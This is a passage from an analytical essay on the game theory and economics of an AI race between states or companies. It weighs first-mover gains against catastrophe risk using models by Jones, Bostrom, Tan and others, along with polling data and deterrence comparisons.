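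The value placed on sovereignty therefore matters much more than the economic forecasts. A government would have to consider losing sovereignty about 72 per cent as bad as the death of all its citizens to justify an added risk of 15 points, but only 2 per cent as bad to justify one point. These percentages assume that losing the race always means losing sovereignty. If it did so only one time in ten, losing sovereignty would have to be ten times as bad to justify the same added risk. Even if it were as bad as the death of all citizens, it would then justify only 2.6 points.

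### How much is extra wealth worth?

The dollar calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable, although a tenth car adds much less to a person's life than a first. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk humanity should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

He starts from what people already pay for safety. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or six times the roughly $40,000 that person consumes in a year. He therefore sets utility at 0 for being dead and 6 for living at today's level of consumption. Under *logarithmic utility*, each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, without limit. But economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster, at a rate measured by γ (gamma), which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ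 is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption then raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, when the expected loss from a 1 per cent chance of death equals the gain from 10 per cent growth. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. When γ is 2, life reaches that value much sooner, and people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they shouldn't start at all under either assumption about utility.

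In the second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the right-hand column, AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| What AI does to consumption | γ | Highest acceptable risk | With doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
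| 10% growth | 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% | 27% |
| Infinite at once | 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 93% | 95% |
| Infinite at once | 2 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Infinite at once | 3 | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, which on its own would justify a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth would eventually have provided half of that gain, which halves the acceptable risk to one in 14, or 7.1 per cent.

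Jones asks whether humanity should use AI at all, but the ceiling on utility also applies to a state weighing what it would gain by being first. Suppose that γ is 2, that winning would give the state's citizens infinite consumption, and that losing would leave their consumption at today's level. If racing still raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it adds 0.2 to an expected utility of more than 6. The state then breaks even at an added risk of catastrophe of about 3 per cent, and no amount of wealth from AI would justify a higher one. A first-mover advantage of $1,000 trillion would justify a risk of 5.9 per cent when measured in dollars, but only about 2 per cent when measured in utility.

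This affects which stake grows faster. If γ is 2 or more, the economic prize can keep growing in dollars while its value to the winner hardly changes. Becoming richer also makes a catastrophe worse, because people then have better lives to lose. With logarithmic utility, the prize's value can keep growing along with the danger for much longer. But logarithmic utility also implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that people value wealth this way. Poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption, so a poor country could reasonably accept a gamble that a rich one would refuse.

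### Longer lives and the cost of delay

Longer lives change the answer because each extra year gives people a whole year of utility rather than a small improvement to a year they would have had anyway. In the second model, doubling life expectancy increases the discounted value of a life by a third even if consumption stays the same. That gain alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction, which is why the acceptable risk in the right-hand column hardly falls between a γ of 2 and a γ of 3.

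The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

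These limits assume that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 97 per cent limit falls to about 44 per cent. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, so adding up years of life overstates how much risk they would accept.

A launch can also be delayed rather than abandoned. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. Bostrom's model uses a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which matches an average remaining life of 40 years but overstates the deaths during a short delay. In the model, waiting is worthwhile only while the benefit of reducing the risk through safety research exceeds the loss from those deaths. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value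 each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points, which barely makes up for the deaths. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks at that rate of safety progress.

| Risk if launched now | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

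Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it widely. This is close to the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late, and nearly the opposite of the best plan in Gan's baseline. Bostrom doesn't present this plan as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly designed pause could push development into secret projects or make countries compete harder.

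For a state in a race, the harm from delay could matter more than the economic prize. On Bostrom's undiscounted assumptions, getting a safe superintelligence a year sooner is worth about 2.4 percentage points of added catastrophe risk to people alive today, four times what the $100 trillion advantage justifies. At today's actual death rate, it would be worth only about 0.7 points. But if the loser's citizens can get the same medicines, this benefit makes mutual pacing less attractive to both sides without increasing the first-mover advantage. If delay harmed each side more than the catastrophe risk it avoided, both would prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, and the game would be a deadlock.

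That conclusion depends heavily on the medical advances. A superintelligence could make people much richer without lengthening their lives by centuries, and then the low limits for wealth alone would apply.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Countries can also spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States' annual GDP per person of about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

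His model starts with a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of its GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, although in a third of them it is zero.

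These percentages look too high. Ten years at 15.8 per cent would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The equations appear to treat ten years of spending as costing the same as one year. With this corrected, Jones's original assumptions justify no spending, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, which was the median answer to two of the three survey questions put to AI researchers in 2023, the country should still spend about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

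Pacing would cost a similar amount. The country in the earlier example would give up the $20 trillion it expected to gain by racing, which equals about 7 per cent of its GDP each year for ten years.

### Where the method breaks down

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. Someone who would accept $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying wouldn't accept $10 million for certain death, so multiplying $10 million by a whole population probably understates how bad extinction would be. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people see the two very differently. If only 10 per cent died, the survivors could rebuild, and counting that would lower the acceptable risk.

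Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. In one variation, Jones adds a single future generation as large as the present one and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. That triples the loss and, in the earlier example, would lower the break-even risk from 0.6 to 0.2 per cent. Counting trillions of possible descendants would make almost any added risk unacceptable. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, object that this reasoning would also require people today to make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

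Caring more about the future can also justify taking more risk if AI lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same. If AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would also live longer and the population would grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

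The totals are also very uncertain. The present values in the first table differ by a factor of more than 50, and the estimates of added risk are mostly assumptions. Better growth forecasts would narrow the range for the economic prize, but a government couldn't use them to estimate how much its citizens would risk to avoid foreign control.

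## Near and certain gains against uncertain disaster

Even if a government could express both stakes in dollars, it might not weigh them equally. The gains from racing begin within a few years, are easy to picture and belong to whoever wins them, while the catastrophe may come much later, has never happened and would fall on everyone. These differences mostly lead a government to give the danger less weight than its expected cost, though some can also lead it to give the danger more.

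### Gains that come first

Suppose that racing brings a gain of 100 in two years and an expected catastrophe loss of 100 in ten. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, which is typical in macroeconomic models, the gain is worth 91 today and the loss 61. But individuals are usually much less patient. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which people's average rate was about 33 per cent. At that rate the gain is worth 57 today and the loss only 6.

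The table shows how many times larger than the gain the expected loss must be before the two balance.

| Gain arrives | Loss arrives | At 5% a year | At 33% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | In 10 years | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| In 2 years | In 6 years | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| In 2 years | In 2 years | 1 | 1 |

If the gain from racing and the catastrophe would both arrive in two years, discounting shrinks them equally and creates no bias towards racing, however impatient the player is. If the catastrophe would come eight years after the gain and the player discounts at 33 per cent a year, the loss from catastrophe in Abraham and colleagues' game would have to be almost ten times the gain from racing for mutual restraint to be stable.

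Governments ought to have a discount rate closer to 5 per cent than to 33, but the people who run them have shorter time horizons. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party has to win a presidential election every four years, which gives it a reason to choose policies that bring benefits quickly. A loss ten years from now may fall in another party's term.

Shorter AI timelines reduce this bias by bringing the danger closer to the early gains, and several forecasters have shortened theirs. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By the project's November update, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate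 slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September Amodei thought swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

Other forecasts give much later dates. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list expected dates for AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2032 in April 2026, while AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047. Suppose that catastrophe would come as soon as such AI did, and the gain from racing would come in 2028. For a player who believed the 2047 date, the loss would have to be 2.5 times the gain to offset it at a 5 per cent discount rate, and more than 200 times at 33 per cent. So two governments could agree on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, and still disagree about racing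 because they expected the catastrophe at different times.

The delay between gain and disaster also depends on the kind of gain. A company can earn money from coding agents years before any AI could take over the world. A decisive military advantage, if AI can provide one, would come from roughly the same systems that create the danger, so discounting does little to make it outweigh the danger. The bias towards near gains is therefore strongest for commercial ones. Shorter timelines can help restraint, but in the repeated game they also leave less time to punish a country that cheats.

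### When fear makes people impatient

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that believing in the danger can itself make people less patient. In their model, each person has some chance of dying every year, and humanity has some chance of going extinct. A purely selfish person discounts the future for both, since either would prevent them from enjoying it. A person who cares about their descendants as much as themselves doesn't need to discount for their own death if the population is stable, because their children will still be there. But even this person discounts for extinction, because it would end the whole family line.

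In the earlier case of a gain in two years and a loss in ten, discounted at 5 per cent, the loss had to be 1.5 times the gain to offset it. If a player also came to believe that humanity had a 10 per cent chance of going extinct every year, the loss would have to be 3.4 times the gain.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it. Whether this is true depends on how the investment reduces the risk. Suppose that every year of survival is equally valuable and that people discount the future at 5 per cent a year for reasons other than extinction risk. A measure that permanently cuts the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points fits their conclusion, because it is worth about 0.4 years of survival if the risk starts at 0.1 per cent but only 0.2 years if it starts at 2 per cent. But a measure that permanently halves the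 risk is worth 0.2 years at the lower starting risk and 2.4 years at the higher one, and its value keeps rising until the starting risk reaches about 7 per cent a year.

Pacing is probably more like the second measure. In Gan's model, for example, extra safety knowledge cuts the hazard by a proportion, so the reduction is larger when the hazard is high. Growiec and Prettner also make an exception for measures that people believe will work, and suggest that a pause in developing dangerous capabilities could be one. Warnings about extinction are therefore most likely to backfire when nobody offers a remedy that people believe will work.

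### Not knowing where the danger begins

Uncertainty can weaken restraint even when everyone is patient. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but the researchers didn't tell the students that.

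Before buying chips, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had bought their chips.

| Threshold | Loss per person | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
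| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | None |

Uncertainty about the threshold for disaster sharply reduced cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not. The students pledged about 15 chips each in all four versions of the experiment. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but about four-fifths bought fewer when they didn't know it.

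The payoffs explain why. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 15 chips each. The tenth student can save €1 by buying 14 chips instead of 15, but then loses €15. Because every chip is decisive, this is a coordination game. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 payment but pays €1 for the chip. The buyer would lose €0.80 overall, although the group as a whole would gain €1 after the cost of the chip. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the loss doesn't have this effect, because falling one chip short still costs €15 on average.

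The amount of uncertainty matters too. By the same arithmetic, a chip pays for itself if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips, because it then lowers the chance of disaster by more than six percentage points. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg ran further experiments around a dividing line of this kind and found that behaviour changed sharply there. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of this research, even a very uncertain threshold is better than none. The students in the original experiment also bought far more chips than the zero expected of self-interested players.

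The similar threshold for AI is the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle. Nobody knows where it is, and experts' estimates of the total risk run from almost zero to 99 per cent. With this much uncertainty, AI developers resemble the groups that failed. They might agree that they should stop short of the threshold, promise to slow down, and then each do a bit less than they promised because no single step seems likely to be fatal.

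But the race for AI may have only two main players, and the loss could be much larger relative to what they give up through restraint. Both would make restraint much easier to sustain. With ten players and a threshold between 100 and 200, buying every chip is an equilibrium only if each player stands to lose at least €95. In a version scaled down to two players, with a threshold between 20 and 40, a loss of €19 each would be enough. Two states that feared extinction could therefore sustain restraint despite considerable uncertainty, provided each trusted the other to do the same.

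Other differences make the AI case harder. The students all knew the same range of possible thresholds, whereas AI developers disagree about whether there is a threshold nearby. A generous student could make up for a selfish one, but restraint by one developer may not make up for recklessness by another. But the students chose only once, while developers might learn from near misses that they were getting close to a threshold. The experiment is good evidence that an unknown threshold makes vague promises unreliable, but weaker evidence about what two governments would do when survival was at stake.

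### Is the perceived danger rising?

People may also underrate a disaster unlike any they have seen. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, followed by climate change with 34 per cent and a pandemic with 26 per cent. All three have some precedent or are already under way.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising, which in their model makes a mutual pause more likely. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and polls from the same year. They also cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. This evidence shows the issue became prominent quickly,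 but most of it is from 2023, and a single poll can't show a trend.

The pollster YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will end the human race, and their concern hasn't risen steadily. In April 2023, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 per cent that November (YouGov, 2023), then 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June (YouGov, 2025).

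More recent polls found greater concern, but they used different questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and 17 per cent were almost certain it could. Both polls are from September 2026, the month in which, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports, a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei called for a slowdown days later. Some of the concern in the polls may fade as these events leave the news.

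Broader measures have moved less. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in 2026. Gallup (2026) finds that 27 per cent trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but more than in 2023 or 2024. Fear of extinction has probably grown since 2025, but there is little sign of a steady climb since 2023.

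### Is the perceived prize rising as fast?

Roussel and colleagues vary only the perceived danger, so they don't consider whether the perceived prize has also grown. Among the American public, it may have shrunk. McClain and Park report that the share who are more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18 per cent in 2021 to 9 per cent in 2026. However, someone can dislike AI in daily life and still want their country to have it first. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, while 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. A single survey can't show which way opinion on this is moving.

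In the same survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, although most measurements put American models several months ahead. Wrongly believing it is behind could lead a country to race when it would otherwise have paused, because in Roussel and colleagues' model it takes a worse catastrophe to deter a laggard than a leader.

Polls that ask people to choose between safety and leadership get mixed results. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) also reports that a majority favoured stricter rules in April. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that Politico's respondents were split over whether to slow down at the risk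 of falling behind other countries.

The beliefs of company and government leaders matter more, and they differ. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest AI companies now publicly favour safety over growth. President Trump responded that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, and he has said the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. Perceived danger therefore seems to have risen most clearly among company leaders, while Trump still emphasises the prize. But public statements are imperfect evidence of belief, since a company may want regulation that burdens its rivals and a president may want to look strong.

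### When the disaster weighs too much

People can also give a disaster too much weight. If extinction were infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero would outweigh every finite gain, however weak the argument for that chance. This reasoning would rule out almost any powerful technology, because nobody can prove that its risk of causing extinction is exactly zero.

A very large but finite loss avoids this problem and can still justify great caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk couldn't be eliminated. As in Jones's models, the answer can change if people's wellbeing rises without limit as they get richer, so an unlimited gain can distort the comparison as much as an unlimited loss. Even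 then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

Vivid fears can also distort it, and not always towards restraint. The 17 per cent of Americans who are almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity may be overrating the danger. But people can also exaggerate the threat of foreign domination, which is easier to picture than a loss of control over AI because countries have conquered one another throughout history. That makes coming second look worse and racing more attractive. The Politico poll suggests that such concerns can matter even where people largely agree about the danger from AI. Sixty per cent of Trump voters and 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Yet 40 per cent of Trump voters wanted to continue building powerful AI for its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of Harris voters, and Trump voters were especially likely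 to prioritise keeping a lead over China and other countries.

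## Why a shared catastrophe may fail to deter

A government can judge the danger correctly, give it full weight and still race, if it thinks the danger will be the same whatever it does. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan, a finance researcher, models this idea and concludes that making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race.

### Leading and following

In Tan's model, either of two players can deploy AGI. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The AGI is safe with probability *p*. If it is safe, it is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. If it isn't, there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The leader also pays a cost *K* to deploy. Their expected payoffs are:

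- leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *K*
- follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, is in both payoffs, because an unsafe AGI harms the player that stood aside as much as the player that deployed it. When a player compares leading with following, this loss cancels out. If the follower's share is less than half, leading is better when

*V* > *K* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*).

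Tan calls this value of the prize the *preemption threshold*, and it doesn't depend on *D*. The loss doesn't cancel when a player compares leading with a world in which nobody deploys AGI, which is worth 0. By that standard, leading is worthwhile only when

*V* > (*K* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*).

This is the *survival threshold*, and it rises with *D*.

Suppose that deploying costs 1, the AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and the loser gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 2 and the survival threshold is 2 + *D*. When the prize is between these thresholds, each player expects to lose by deploying but would lose more by letting its rival deploy. Tan calls this range the *suicide region*. The table shows what happens when the prize is 8.

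| Cost of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading | Prizes for which players deploy at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | −5 | 3 | 2 to 12 |
| 100 | −47 | −50 | 3 | 2 to 102 |

A catastrophe ten times as harmful leaves both players far worse off, but leading is still better by 3, so neither has any more reason to wait. The range of prizes for which they deploy at a loss also widens. Its width, the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, is *D* in this example. Tan subtracts them in the opposite order, but his conclusion that the range widens is correct.

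The players don't wait for the prize to grow, either. If A planned to deploy when the prize reached 8, B would do better to deploy at 7.9, and A would then do better to deploy at 7.8. They would keep moving their plans earlier until the prize was worth only 2, at which point leading is no better than following.

In this model, then, the players' choice doesn't depend on which stake grows faster. Suppose the prize doubles from 20 to 40 while the cost of catastrophe rises from 10 to 100. The leader's expected payoff falls from 4 to −31, but the advantage of leading rises from 9 to 19, so each player has a stronger reason to win the race even though it has become much worse for both.

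The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability does not entirely. A leader gets the prize only if its AGI is safe, so the preemption threshold rises from 2 to 10 if the chance of safety falls from 50 to 10 per cent, and to 100 if it falls to 1 per cent. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) raises this as the strongest objection to its own claim that the race is a permanent prisoner's dilemma. Racing makes it harder to solve the safety problem, so a player that races alone may never get the prize.

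A different model gives Tan's result some support. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

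Tan also points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning about existential risk. This is weak evidence for the model, since leaders who didn't believe the warnings would have sped up too.

### Why nuclear deterrence is different

During the Cold War, fear of a shared catastrophe seemed to restrain both sides. As Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a superpower that attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike.

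Tan expresses this in the same algebra. A state that doesn't strike stays at peace, which is worth about 0. If it strikes first, it disarms its enemy with probability *p* and otherwise suffers retaliation that does damage *D*. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (*K* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*, which is the survival threshold when the loser gets nothing. With the earlier numbers, raising *D* from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 12 to 102. If *p* is only 10 per cent, the same increase raises it from 100 to 910.

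The two cases differ because Tan assumes that a state that waits in the nuclear case remains at peace, while a player that waits in the AGI case sees its rival deploy. But a state that believed enemy missiles were about to launch would have much less reason to hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a nuclear standoff in which striking first can destroy some of the enemy's missiles. If the enemy would otherwise hold its fire, a state gets −2 by striking and 0 by refraining. If the enemy is going to strike, the state gets −4 by striking and −5 by refraining. Nuclear deterrence therefore also depends on each side expecting the other to wait.

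That expectation was probably easier to sustain with nuclear weapons. *Why AGI is not like climate change* notes that nuclear tests leave seismic and atmospheric traces, whereas companies develop AI in data centres that are hard to inspect. Governments also had decades to build nuclear treaties. A nuclear attacker feared deliberate retaliation, while a reckless AI developer has to fear its own system, a danger that many people dispute. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of Tan's argument for policymakers, describes mutual destruction in the AGI race as "merely a baseline condition".

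Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal described in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, would bring retaliation back. The United States would threaten to retaliate against any rival's destabilising AI project. Retaliation hits only the player that races, so it doesn't cancel out of the comparison between leading and following. In Tan's example, retaliation that was certain to lower the leader's payoff by 5 would raise the preemption threshold from 2 to 12, while even an enormous increase in the shared catastrophe wouldn't change it. Tan's remedies, liability for unsafe deployment and a share of the prize for the loser, also work by making leading less attractive relative to following.

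### Racing to keep AI out of a less careful rival's hands

So far both players' AGI has been equally safe. If a player thinks its own is safer than its rival's, the catastrophe term returns, but as a reason to race. Let *r* be the chance that the rival's AGI would be safe. If the loser gets nothing, the advantage of leading is

*pV* − *K* + (*p* − *r*)*D*.

Tan calls the last term the *saviour premium*, meaning the expected harm that a player thinks it would prevent by deploying first. The table shows the smallest prize for which a player would rather lead than follow.

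| Player's view | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a 50% chance of being safe | 2 | 2 |
| Own AGI 50%, rival's 40% | 0 | −18 |
| Own AGI 40%, rival's 50% | 5 | 27.5 |

A player that thinks it is ten points safer than its rival would lead even for no prize if a catastrophe meant a loss of 10. If the loss were 100, the player would lead even if having a safe AGI made it worse off. The people most afraid of AI can therefore have the strongest reason to build it first. By contrast, a player that admits it is less careful than its rival becomes more willing to stand aside as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

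Few developers are likely to admit that, and two rivals can each believe they are the safer one. Tan finds the saviour motive in statements by the heads of AI companies. Elon Musk, for example, presented xAI as a corrective to rivals whose AI he considered misaligned. Sam Altman's argument that American-led AGI is a hedge against authoritarian alternatives fits less well, because it is more about who would control AGI than whose AGI would be safer.

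Even a developer that really is more careful than its rival can lose its safety advantage by hurrying. Tan assumes that the chance of safety rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If two years of research gives a developer a 50 per cent chance of safety, deploying six months sooner lowers that chance to about 40 per cent. If its rival would have waited the full two years and reached 40 per cent, deploying early does not make the world safer.

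Tan also expects a limited AI disaster, or *warning shot*, to do little to slow the race. It might make players think a full catastrophe would be worse, but that cancels out because they would suffer the catastrophe whether they or a rival caused it. Players who thought they were safer developers than their rival would race harder. However, a developer could learn from an accident that its own safety methods don't work, which would weaken its reason to lead.

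### If the rival would wait too

All of this depends on the rival deploying if the player doesn't. Tan acknowledges this. His model begins with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default.

To see how much this matters, suppose the rival might wait, that both get 0 if neither deploys, and that each has an even chance of leading if both try to deploy. With a prize of 8 and a catastrophe cost of 10, a player's payoffs are:

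| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 0 | −5 |
| **Player deploys** | −2 | −3.5 |

This is a coordination game, as is every other case in the suicide region, because a lone leader there always expects to lose and a follower expects to lose more. So when a worse catastrophe widens the region, it also widens the range of prizes for which mutual restraint would be stable. With a prize of 20, for instance, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe means a loss of 10, but in a coordination game if it means a loss of 100.

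A larger loss from catastrophe also reduces how much a player needs to trust its rival to wait. In the table, a player does better to wait if it thinks its rival is at least 43 per cent likely to wait. If the loss were 100, just over 3 per cent would be enough. A loss that large would fail to deter only a player that is almost certain its rival will deploy.

That certainty is even harder to justify if racing makes the rival more likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. In Abraham and colleagues' game, with a gain from racing of 20 and a shared cost of 30, a country had to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would pace for pacing to be the better choice. If racing would certainly provoke the rival to race, a 40 per cent chance that the rival would respond to pacing by pacing too would be enough.

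*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such responses. Two companies advance their technology until each decides to stop for good, and the danger depends only on how advanced the leading company's technology is. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger outweighs the extra profit from continuing alone. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

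In one example, a company whose equally advanced rival has stopped development can increase its profits at a rate of 80 per cent a year by continuing. The hazard of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent a year and rises as the technology improves. Both companies stop by the time it reaches 80 per cent a year, after about three and a half years. If the hazard were twice as high at every level of technology, they would stop within 1.7 years. Greater danger restrains these companies, but they still let the hazard become very high before they stop.

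But the result depends on each company seeing when its rival stops. If it sees this only after a delay, a company that stops loses ground while its rival carries on, and both remain in danger. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In another version, each company suspects that the other might never stop, whatever happens, and enough suspicion makes every equilibrium end in disaster. Tan's assumption about the rival is close to this extreme.

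When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could bring the expected loss from a catastrophe back into the leader's decision. If a leader could confirm that its rival was far from being able to deploy, it would be free to compare deploying with waiting, and would stop when the expected loss was too high. He expects this to work less well near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

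### How much danger a second racer adds

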